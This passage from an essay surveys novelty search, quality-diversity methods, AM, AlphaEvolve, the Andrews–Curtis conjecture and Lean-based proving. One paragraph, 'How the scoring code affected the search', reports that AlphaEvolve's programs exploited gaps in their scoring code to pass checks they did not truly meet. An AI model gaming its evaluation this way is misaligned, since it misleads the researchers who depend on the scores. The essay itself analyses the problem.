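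This could take as long as trying everything, but Lehman and Stanley point out that many different control programs make a robot stop in the same place. The space of behaviours is no bigger than the maze, even if the space of programs is infinite.

The program also checks each candidate against the goal, but only to determine when to stop. Novelty search therefore keeps a goal test of the kind McCarthy described but gives up the measure of partial success. The test works in a maze, where the exit has a known position, but novelty search by itself provides no way to tell when it has found a good novel.

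### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tried the method on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the exit. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An established algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding connections. One version of the search scored each robot by how close to the exit it stopped, another by novelty, and a third at random.

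In the easier maze, objective-based search and novelty search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but objective-based search took about 56,000 trials on average and novelty search about 18,000. The version with random scores succeeded in 21 runs. In the harder maze, the search had to pass through behaviours that scored much worse on distance before it could find the way out.

| Version of the harder maze | What the program rewarded | Successful runs |
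|---|---|---|
| Standard | Stopping near the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Standard | Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 |
| Standard | New stopping points | 39 of 40 |
| Standard | New distances from the exit | 11 of 40 |
| Two outer walls removed | Stopping near the exit | 2 of 100 |
| Two outer walls removed | New stopping points | 5 of 100 |

Nearness to the exit was no better a guide than chance. This was partly because Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, and the result doesn't show how common such problems are. A better objective, such as walking distance through the corridors, would also have helped because it has no misleading dead ends. But calculating that distance requires a map of the maze, and nobody has an equivalent map for an unproved theorem.

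A second experiment used a less contrived problem, teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Robots evolved with novelty search travelled 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those rewarded for distance. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. At first every robot falls over, and an objective based on distance favours those that fall the farthest. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until there are none left, and then a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

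The results from the maze without outer walls are probably the most relevant to literature. A robot that leaves the maze can stop in endless new places outside without learning anything about corridors. Similarly, a program that rewarded only difference could produce gibberish indefinitely, because two random strings of 1,000 tokens differ almost everywhere. Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring every candidate to meet some minimal criterion. For text, the criterion could be readability, enforced by a pretrained model.

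They don't claim that novelty search is generally better than following an objective. It doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary search to refine promising results.

### Breeding pictures without a target

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the argument on pictures that people had already found on Picbreeder, a website where users bred images. Users picked the most appealing images from a small set, and the site produced altered copies of them. Users could publish the results for others to continue from. Each image came from a network of simple mathematical functions that calculated the shade of every pixel from its position, and NEAT altered these networks. One line of images reached a convincing skull in 74 generations, passing through a crescent, a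 doughnut and a dish.

Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve six published images again with the same software, replacing the user with a score for similarity to the target. They made 20 attempts at each image, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations originally | Successful attempts | Connections in original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
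| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

Each failed attempt went through up to 4.5 million images, while the skull's line of descent, at 15 images a generation, involved about 1,110. This comparison overstates Picbreeder's advantage because it leaves out the images on lines that never led to a skull.

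Woolley and Stanley respond to the objection that the similarity score was poor by arguing that a more accurate one would have made the results worse. It would have heavily penalised the early ancestors of the Eye, which look nothing like an eye. Searches guided by the score also succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when the researchers supplied the correct network structure for the Simple image and left only five connection strengths to tune. Some of the difficulty therefore came from searching for the structure and the strengths together, which gives some support to the view that the search space is to blame.

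A more serious problem with the comparison is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them, so it included only images that the users' search had already reached. Picbreeder users who set out to breed a butterfly or a flower generally fail too, and breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment shows that a particular image is very hard to reach by aiming at it, but not that a search without a target would reach that image more often.

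Woolley and Stanley largely accept this, and propose judging an algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things rather than whether it can produce one of them again. That standard suits novels better than conjectures. A novelist can abandon one book for a better idea, but proving a different theorem doesn't settle the original question, even if mathematicians are glad to have the new result.

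Picbreeder's users also judged the results at every step by choosing what they liked. The search had no fixed target, and nobody had to write the users' preferences down, but a program that worked without people would need something to replace their judgment.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Unlike novelty search, quality-diversity search takes quality into account, but it makes candidates compete only with others of the same kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used versions. The user chooses a measure of performance and some features that should vary. For robots, the measure might be speed and the features height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten bands each gives a grid of 100 cells.

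The program first places random designs in the grid, then repeats a cycle. It picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design there, and measures the speed, height and weight of the result. The new design goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow, tall robot stays in the grid until the program finds a faster one of its height and weight, and an altered copy of it may turn out to be the fastest in another cell. The grid therefore keeps stepping stones that a search for the fastest robot overall would discard.

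Unlike height, a story's genre can't be measured with a simple formula, so Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used a language model instead. In one experiment, the program wrote stories about a spy and a politician and sorted them on a grid by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic. A model wrote each new story from a prompt containing earlier ones. The program then asked a model a yes-or-no question about the story's quality or relevance and turned the probabilities of the two answers into a score. It used a similar method to place each story on the grid.

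Over 2,000 rounds, this filled the grid with higher-scoring stories than sampling from fixed examples or searching for quality alone. In one cell, the best story from the quality-only search didn't contain a spy. A search that maximises a model's ratings should do well by those ratings, so the human evaluation is more informative. People agreed reasonably well with the model about how good the texts were and what kind they were. But the researchers had chosen the topics, the features and the example texts that started the search. They also spaced the cells unevenly, because equal steps in the model's probabilities did not match the changes readers noticed.

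Findings by Jiang and colleagues (2025) and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt both measurements. Once most cells hold decent stories, the judge mainly compares stories of similar quality, and models agree less with people on those comparisons. Selecting stories by an embedding-based novelty score might also fill the archive with rewordings.

### Novel and learnable

Whether something counts as an innovation depends partly on the observer. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a bicycle with gears, which looks like an advance only if there are hills and people who want to climb them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

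Suppose the observer has seen the first t products and tries to predict product number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and E its average over chance variation. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so there is always something harder to predict further ahead. It is learnable if seeing more products always helps, which means that for every t < t′ < T

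E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A television showing static is not open-ended, because once a viewer has learned that the dots are random, nothing later is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, because its successive versions kept finding surprising ways to win and people who studied them played better. Yet AlphaGo's objective was always to win. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense with a fixed objective, at least when self-play keeps changing the opponent.

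The definition also admits some dull systems, such as a program that tosses a coin forever and prints the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses, the best prediction for any later total is the current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of tosses in between. The error is 10 for toss 110 and 100 for toss 200, so later totals are always harder to predict. After 50 more tosses, the error for toss 200 falls to 50, so watching longer improves the prediction, and the program passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody cares about the running total, since they use the observer's choice of error measure to account for what is interesting. But then the observer has to supply a measure of interest, which nobody knows how to write down.

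They describe the field's main difficulty as structuring the search space so that it regularly yields things people find both new and interesting. Their examples suggest that a space can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too narrow, the system eventually stops finding new things. AdA, an agent that learns games in simulated 3D worlds, had 25 billion task variants to practise on, yet novelty still began to level off after about a month of training. The size of its network was also a limit. If the space is too broad, the system can keep finding new things, but few of them will be interesting. They warn that a system searching all of mathematics, for example, might get lost in obscure theorems.

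eternal neophyte complained about defining the space, whereas the trouble here is arranging it so that a small change to one interesting thing often produces another. Whether an arrangement achieves this depends on what counts as interesting, so the difficulty lies partly in the objective.

### Who decides what counts as different

A critic can say that novelty search still brings in an objective indirectly, because someone has to choose the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley concede that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and they ran extra experiments to test how much the choice matters. Recording 200 positions along a robot's route instead of only the last made no significant difference. Neither did rounding the last position to a grid, until the grid was very coarse. With only 16 squares, the search still succeeded but took about three times as many trials.

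Describing a robot only by its distance from the exit was much worse, with 11 successes in 40. Robots equally far from the exit counted as the same even if they were in different parts of the maze, so the search could miss a stepping stone. All the descriptions that worked well recorded where the robot was, which is relevant to reaching the exit. If the program had recorded only top speed, reaching the exit would not have counted as new.

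Still, a behaviour description requires less knowledge than a good objective. A person can see that position matters in a maze without knowing the way out. In fiction it is harder to tell which features matter. On a grid of genres and endings, the first happy romance written entirely as letters would share a cell with every other happy romance, so the program would discard it unless the judge preferred it to the one already there.

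One reply is to let a judge, rather than a fixed list of features, decide what is interestingly different. In another paper, Woolley and Stanley combined novelty search with a person who selected interesting behaviours on a screen. Jeff Clune, one of the inventors of MAP-Elites, and his colleagues have since given that role to language models. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes two of their systems from 2024. In OMNI-EPIC, one model invents a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for it, and another decides whether the task is interesting enough to keep. Starting from a few examples, such as kicking a ball through posts, the system produced more than 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant, before the cost of computing stopped the experiment.

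The other system, Intelligent Go-Explore, plays text games and uses GPT-4 to choose which saved positions to return to. It won 22 of 25 coin-collecting games, while four simpler methods won none. Those methods didn't save positions, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-4's choices and how much came from saving positions.

Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Science News that such systems aren't truly open-ended, because their language models have learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University thought the models' conventional taste might sometimes help by favouring ideas that are new but not too new. Both could be right, since a conventional judge may be good at recognising a worthwhile variation on dodgeball but would probably be less useful for transformational creativity. A model trained only on tonal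 music, for example, might well have rejected Schoenberg's atonal pieces.

Putting the archive in the prompt lets a language model detect repetition but does little to change its preferences. Picbreeder's users had many conflicting tastes, so an odd-looking image could survive if just one person liked it enough to continue from it. A single language model replaces all those users with one set of preferences. Adding more models may not restore much of the variety if their preferences are as similar as their answers.

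## Does the choice of space still matter when computing power is plentiful?

The replier on LessWrong argued that any sufficiently general space will do, and Sutton argued that methods which exploit growing computing power win in the end. If both are right, a well-chosen space should matter less as computing gets cheaper. Problems with an exact objective are the best place to test this, because a vague score can't be the reason for a failure. Researchers can change either the representation or the amount of computing and see which affects the results.

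The argument about representation started with an older program that had no exact objective. Its designer later attributed both its success and its failure to the programming language he had written it in.

### AM and its programming language

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) did simple mathematical research without a particular theorem to prove. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it started with a hundred sketchy concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) for defining and studying new concepts. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that every whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

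*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces some of the steps. AM began with a short function in the programming language Lisp that tests whether two lists are equal. Such a function can check that the first elements match and that the remainders of the lists are equal too. Deleting the check on the first elements leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. From a test of that kind, AM produced a function that turned every element of a list into the same symbol, T, so that lists of equal length became identical. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers". Later, AM identified factorisations with exactly two factors, examined which numbers had them, and so arrived at the primes.

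AM eventually stalled, apparently because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat thought he could fix this by making heuristics one more field for the program to explore. This was much harder than he expected, and the difficulty changed his view of why AM had worked. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM as essentially a program that altered pieces of Lisp code. Because Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, routine alterations, such as removing a recursion or composing two functions, often turned one useful mathematical concept into another. The same alterations to heuristics almost always produced useless rules, and often harmful ones.

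In Lisp, the density of good solutions was high around a useful concept but low around a useful heuristic. Lenat and Brown concluded more generally in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that representation has a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

For AM's successor, EURISKO, Lenat designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes then usually produced a meaningful rule. EURISKO worked in eight domains, including fleet design for a war game called Traveller. According to George Johnson, most of its human opponents in a tournament surrendered within the first few minutes of battle.

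This is a plausible diagnosis, but nobody tested it by running AM's heuristics on the same mathematics in a less suitable language. When Lenat switched from mathematics to heuristics, he changed both the subject and how well Lisp suited it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance, which makes it hard to say how much each part contributed. Lenat also supplied some of the meaning himself. Haase points out that Lenat's choice of name connected lists of Ts to the idea of number.

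Haase gives another reason why AM stalled. The rule that produced numbers could recognise only a few ways of grouping lists, and its output had no structure that the rule could work on again, so AM used it only once. More computing time would not have helped that rule, since it had nothing left to apply to. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to feed its new concepts back into the process that forms concepts.

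### Spaces where most candidates are good

Julian Togelius asked in 2017 whether one could define a representation in which every way of filling in the details yields a good game. Ashlock and Salge (2019), in *The Riddle of Togelby*, note that a space containing a single good game would trivially qualify, so they looked for spaces that had a high density of good candidates and still offered some variety.

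One example is the street map of a game village. The designer scatters points on a plane and divides it into regions, each consisting of the places nearest to one of the points. The borders of the regions become the streets. Almost any choice of points gives a connected network, so a program can find a usable map without searching.

Ashlock and Salge's most striking results come from self-avoiding walks, paths on a grid that never visit a square twice. Earlier representations had a practical limit of 12 × 12 grids. A representation called "do what's possible" solved 40 × 40 grids, which have about 11 times as many squares. When this method is used to lay out a dungeon, a small machine emits a stream of proposed rooms, and the program places each room that fits and skips the rest. The goal in the walking problem stayed the same, so the improvement is good evidence that representation matters,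 although Ashlock and Salge don't compare how much computing each method used.

Skipping whatever doesn't fit also moves part of the objective into the search space. This is easy when the only test is whether two rooms overlap, because a program can check that immediately, but it would be much harder to skip every room that makes a dungeon boring. Ashlock and Salge mostly produced parts of games, such as maps, and acknowledge that they did not fully answer Togelius's question.

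One of their spaces was dense for no known reason. It contained rules for patterns that grow across a grid and then die out. Each rule was scored by how much of the grid its patterns filled. Rules partway between two high-scoring ones scored at least 200 times as well as random rules. A program could exploit this by starting near good examples, but someone had to find those examples first.

A space dense with good candidates can also lack variety. In a puzzle where players place shapes over numbers, rearranging one good puzzle gives thousands or millions of equally good ones, all with the same underlying solution. The survey *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) says that success depends on a good representation, but calls the evaluation function the most important component. Both can be true, because a dense space saves effort only if the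 searcher can recognise a good candidate.

### Searching for programs that build objects

Suppose we want to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. There are about 10^369 ways to choose the lines. An ordinary search would start with a random choice and add or remove one line at a time, keeping the changes that improve the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why it may be better to search among programs that draw the lines. The best arrangement has a short description as code and can be produced by many different programs, while the many mediocre arrangements where an ordinary search gets stuck may have no short description.

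Ventura and Brown proposed searching for short programs for a similar reason, but here a computer can score each result by counting lines. However, asking a language model for a new program takes far more computing than moving a line, so a search over programs often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. It is worthwhile only if good candidates are correspondingly more common among the programs.

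In DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), a language model wrote variations on a single Python function of up to 20 lines, inside a program whose other parts people had written. The system ran each version, scored the object it built, and gave the model the better versions to vary again. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid that is three points wide in every dimension without taking three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the language model, and larger models brought no benefit.

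Its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The space grew while the number of samples fell, the opposite of what we would expect if success came mainly from a narrow space. But AlphaEvolve also uses stronger language models, includes much more information in its prompts, and can spend hours evaluating one program. Any of these could explain the drop in samples, though better proposals probably contributed.

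Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short on others. They used it differently depending on what they wanted to find.

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write search programs instead of programs that build an object directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One computationally heavy request to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects that takes little computing. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do well later. Georgiev and colleagues report much better results this way than from asking for the object directly. This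 compares two representations under the same goal, but it doesn't hold computing fixed, because a search program also tests far more objects for each request.

When they wanted a general formula, they asked for one program that works for every size of a problem and scored it on many sizes. This worked well for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In the version they studied, space is three-dimensional and each coordinate takes p values, where p is a prime number, before wrapping around. AlphaEvolve found a set with

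p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula for the size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. The improvement was slight, since it affected only the smaller terms of the earlier bound.

A search at one size would have produced a single set of points, and people would have had to guess the pattern. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve wrote better general programs when they showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes. With less data to fit, it seems to have relied more on ideas that carry over to larger cases.

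### How the scoring code affected the search

The choice of score mattered even when the goal was exact. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. Counting the contacts gives no credit for cylinders that nearly touch, and a score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. This illustrates McCarthy's point about partial success, which concerns the objective rather than the space.

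AlphaEvolve's programs also exploited gaps in the scoring code. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it only at a finite number of points, so a candidate can pass without being positive between them. Other programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. An exact objective can therefore become inexact when coded, and a longer search has more chances to find the gaps.

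### The Andrews–Curtis conjecture

Few mathematical problems are as much like a board game as the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, first stated in 1965. In its simplest open form, a position consists of two words made from the letters x and y and their inverses. A letter and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other. Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, list the permitted moves:

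- add one word to the end of the other
- replace a word by its inverse
- put a letter at the front of a word and that letter's inverse at the end

The goal is to reduce the words to x and y alone. The conjecture is that this is always possible if the starting words define the trivial group, which has only one element. Shehper and colleagues count 12 moves at each step, far fewer than in Go, and a program can check for certain whether it has reached the goal.

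Even so, computer searches have failed for more than two decades to solve one position with just 13 letters, despite increasing computing power. One search ruled out every solution in which neither word grows beyond 20 letters. The position may have no solution, which would disprove the conjecture. But Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak have shown that some solvable positions need a huge number of moves. In the families they studied, which don't include the unsolved position, their lower bound is roughly 65,536 moves for a position of 13 letters and 2^65,536 for one of 16. Computer searches have found only solutions with fewer than 1,000 moves.

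Faster computers can't write out 2^65,536 moves one at a time, or resolution proofs for very large mutilated chessboards.

Shehper and colleagues tested ordinary search programs on 1,190 starting positions from a well-known family, allowing each program to visit up to a million positions per problem. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, solved 278. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest pair of words it has found, solved 533. Both had the same moves, goal and limit, so the improvement came from using length to measure progress.

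Length can also be deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. In most of the solutions that greedy search found, the words never grew longer than they were at the start, and the largest increase was five letters. If a problem's words had to grow much longer first, the program would probably use up the million positions before it reached the right one.

They also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the moves. It did better than breadth-first search but not better than greedy search overall, though it solved two positions that greedy search had initially failed on. One of those two differs by a single letter from a position equivalent to the unsolved 13-letter one, so problems that look similar can differ greatly in difficulty.

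Training a program on this problem is difficult because it has no equivalent of an equally strong opponent. An obvious substitute is to generate practice problems by making random moves from the solved position, which guarantees that they have solutions. *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) reports that these problems are either trivially easy or reducible to positions already known to be hard, and a program learns little from either kind.

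### What composite moves changed

Shehper and colleagues changed the moves slightly before running these searches. Inverting a word doesn't change its length, so it gives greedy search no information about progress, and it slowed the program down considerably. They dropped inversion as a separate move and instead let the program add either a word or its inverse to the other word. The program can still reach the same positions, apart from a harmless swap of the two words, but more efficiently.

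They also used composite moves, which combine several basic moves into one. Suppose one of the two words amounts to the equation yx = xyy. A substitution move replaces yx with xyy anywhere in the other word. Doing the same with basic moves requires rotating the word until yx is at the end, making the replacement there, and rotating the word back.

Substitution led to a proof about an infinite family of positions. Greedy search had solved every member of the family in the test set, which encouraged Shehper and colleagues to look for a general proof. They used the equation above, with its variants for inverse letters, to move every x in the second word to the left and every inverse x to the right. The resulting position is simple enough to solve by hand, whatever the second word was at the start. The argument, like the chessboard colouring, covers infinitely many cases that a search would have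 to solve separately.

They combined computing power with composite moves on another family, in which the position for each whole number n has 2n + 7 letters. Nobody had known whether the permitted moves could shorten any of the unsolved ones. After visiting 20 million positions, greedy search reduced the n = 5 case from 17 letters to 16. The researchers studied its moves and, using substitution, proved that n + 11 letters are enough for every n. For n = 100, that shortens the position from 207 letters to 111.

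People applied the composite moves in these proofs, so the results don't measure how much such moves would speed up a program. Adding them could help or hurt. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 basic moves and 12 moves are available at each step. There are about 4 × 10^21 sequences of that length. Now suppose we add 12 composite moves, each made of five basic moves, and four of them in a row solve the problem. There are only 24^4, or about 330,000, sequences of four moves. But if none of the added moves is useful, the solution still takes 20 moves, and there are 24^20 sequences of that length, about a million times as many as before.

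A fixed set of composite moves would also do little for the longest solutions, because replacing every 20 moves with one makes a solution of 2^65,536 moves only 20 times shorter. The program would have to build composite moves from other composite moves, so Haase's requirement that a program be able to reuse its own concepts applies here too. If the solution were regular enough for each new move to do the previous one twice, 65,536 definitions would be enough.

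### What more computing bought

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of computing power on a problem about functions that are never negative, have an area of 1, and are zero outside an interval of width one half. The goal is to find how low the peak can be when one convolves such a function with itself, which means adding up the products of its values at pairs of points. A flat function gives a peak of 2, and a formula that people once thought might be optimal gives about 1.571. Earlier numerical searches had reached 1.50992, and the peak cannot go below 1.28.

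In one experiment, AlphaEvolve ran with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. With 20, it beat the earlier record much sooner than with fewer, but needed more requests to the language model in total to do so.

They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost about 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many requests, so if the requests were of similar length, it cost between a fifteenth and a seventh as much in total. Extra attempts could make up for the cheap model's worse proposals on this problem, but not on a harder one about Nikodym sets, where it never found the most elaborate constructions.

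On another version of the Nikodym problem, a single hint helped AlphaEvolve more than further attempts seemed likely to. The task is to find a set that omits as many of a plane's q² points as possible, while every point in the plane still lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that omitted a number of points proportional to q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set omitting about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that omitted a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this is an increase from 94,000 omitted points to about a million.

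In this experiment, the hint changed the proposals but not the scoring or the space of programs. This supports the third view, that good guidance can account for much of a search's success. But the hint came from people who already knew the answer's size, and no such hint is available for most open problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. They think it works best for results within reach of existing ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

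None of these experiments varied the representation and the amount of computing separately on the same problem, so they can't show whether the value of a good representation shrinks as computing grows. Shehper and colleagues also used only as much computing as a small academic group can afford.

The best recent evidence for the general approach comes from language models that nobody built for a particular kind of mathematical object. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models have resolved many of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. It also credits OpenAI's Astra model with ten results on longstanding problems, one of which shows that non-sofic groups exist. (These are groups that finite permutations cannot approximate.)

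Language models can write any string of tokens, so their search space is extremely general. But they learned to write from human mathematics, in which a word such as "group" or "convolution" stands for a long definition that someone had to invent. The people who developed that vocabulary had therefore chosen much of the representation before training began.

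## Has automatic proof checking made mathematics like a game?

A computer can now check whether a proof is correct about as reliably as it can determine who won a game of Go. The user of a proof assistant such as Lean writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks each step. People can then agree on whether the proof is correct, which they often can't do about the quality of a novel. But Lean only checks the proofs it is given, so someone still has to choose which statements are worth proving and which definitions to make, whereas the rules of Go leave no such choices open.

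### What Lean checks

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses a small theorem to explain how Lean checks a proof: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The user types commands called tactics. One tactic establishes that a ≤ c, and another applies the fact that anything at most c is also at most c + 1. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, a complete record of the argument. A small trusted part of the program, called the kernel, then checks this record against a fixed set of logical rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

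Once someone has fixed the statement to be proved, searching for a proof is a lot like playing a game, with tactics as the moves. But Lean doesn't score incomplete proofs, even nearly finished ones, so a program has to learn which of them look promising, as AlphaZero did with unfinished games.

Automatic checking can show that a proof is correct, but not that the statement was worth proving. A program that earned a point for every new theorem could collect points forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on. Lean also accepts useless definitions, such as calling a number "blue" if it is prime or has exactly 17 digits.

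Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If 3 and 5 are natural numbers, for example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A user who forgets this may prove a theorem that differs from the one they intended.

### AlphaProof's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's training loop to Lean. AlphaZero could play millions of games from one opening position, but a program learning to prove theorems needs many different statements to work on. DeepMind got them by training a language model to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. A neural network then proposed tactics, a tree search followed the promising ones, and Lean checked the results. Each verified proof became training data for the network, which could then attempt harder statements.

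AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so mistranslations were fairly harmless. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and usually has either a proof or a disproof. The range of difficulty also partly served the purpose of a well-matched opponent in a game, because statements that had been too hard became useful practice as the network improved. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof kept training while it worked on each one. It generated variations of the problem, solved the easier ones, and learned from those solutions.

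At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a separate DeepMind program for geometry, it reached the score of a silver medallist. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2025.

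By then, writing proofs in ordinary language had overtaken it. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs without Lean or any other tool, and three former medallists graded them. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that problems at this level were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He saw grading as an obstacle to training on long proofs, because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those."

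OpenAI's result shows that a model can find difficult proofs without using Lean during the search, so automatic proof checking is only part of the explanation for AI's progress in mathematics. The result doesn't show that a model can learn to write proofs without some kind of reliable check, because OpenAI did not disclose how it had scored proofs during training.

### Everything that follows from the axioms

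Formal mathematics is everything derivable from given axioms, and human mathematics is the small part of it that people find and value. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe formal mathematics as a hypergraph, a network in which a link can have several inputs. Each node is a provable statement, and each link connects the inputs of a rule of logic to its output. For example, one rule derives B from A and "A implies B".

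Barkeshli and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show how fast the number of true statements grows. Joining every pair of k true statements with "and" gives about k² new ones. Repeating this gives about k⁴, then k⁸, and about k^(2^j) after j steps. Ten statements become about 10^512 after nine steps, more than the roughly 10^360 possible games of Go. The growth is doubly exponential because each step squares the number of statements, whereas a move in Go only multiplies the number of possible sequences.

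Part of this comes from counting by steps. The statements double in length at each step, and the number of possible strings grows only exponentially with length, as it does for novels. The example is more useful for understanding density. All 10^512 statements are true, and Lean would accept a proof of each, so the density of good solutions would be 100% if correctness were the objective, even though hardly any of the statements would be worth reading.

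### The part that compresses

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that human mathematics is the part of mathematics that people can compress with definitions, lemmas and theorems. They model mathematics as a monoid, here a set of strings of symbols that can be joined. A macro is a new symbol that stands for a longer string, as a definition does. They measure how much a set of macros helps by finding the largest r for which s symbols, including macros, are enough to write every string up to length r.

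If the order of the symbols doesn't matter, a few macros let us write large numbers with far fewer symbols. Suppose we write numbers as strings of ones, so that 1,998 takes 1,998 symbols. If we add macros for 10, 100 and 1,000, each a single symbol, then 27 symbols are enough for any number up to 1,998. Adding a macro for 10,000 and allowing strings to be nine symbols longer extends the range to 19,998. The range grows exponentially with the length of the string, although we need only one new macro for each power of ten.

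If order does matter, macros help much less. There are 2^1,000 strings of a thousand zeros and ones. Even with a dictionary of 1,024 symbols, some of these strings take at least 100 symbols to write, because there are fewer than 2^1,000 shorter sequences of symbols. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of macros grows only polynomially with their length, the range r is at most proportional to s.

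The order of steps matters in a proof, so one might expect mathematics to behave like the second model. The researchers tested this on Mathlib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems that people have written in Lean. For each entry, they measured the length as written, the unfolded length after replacing every defined term with its definition until only primitive terms remained, and the depth, which is the number of layers of definitions in between. The written length was about the same at every depth, while the unfolded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry when unfolded, a result in algebraic geometry, has about 10^104 primitive terms.

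This matches the model in which order doesn't matter. Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics grows only polynomially within formal mathematics, which grows exponentially.

The measurements are good evidence that mathematicians depend on deep layers of definitions, but the inference from the model is weaker. Nobody has identified a set of macros in Mathlib that corresponds to the powers of ten, and Aksenov and colleagues call finding one a deep open problem. Mathlib's contributors also review and rewrite each other's work to make it reusable, which may explain some of the pattern.

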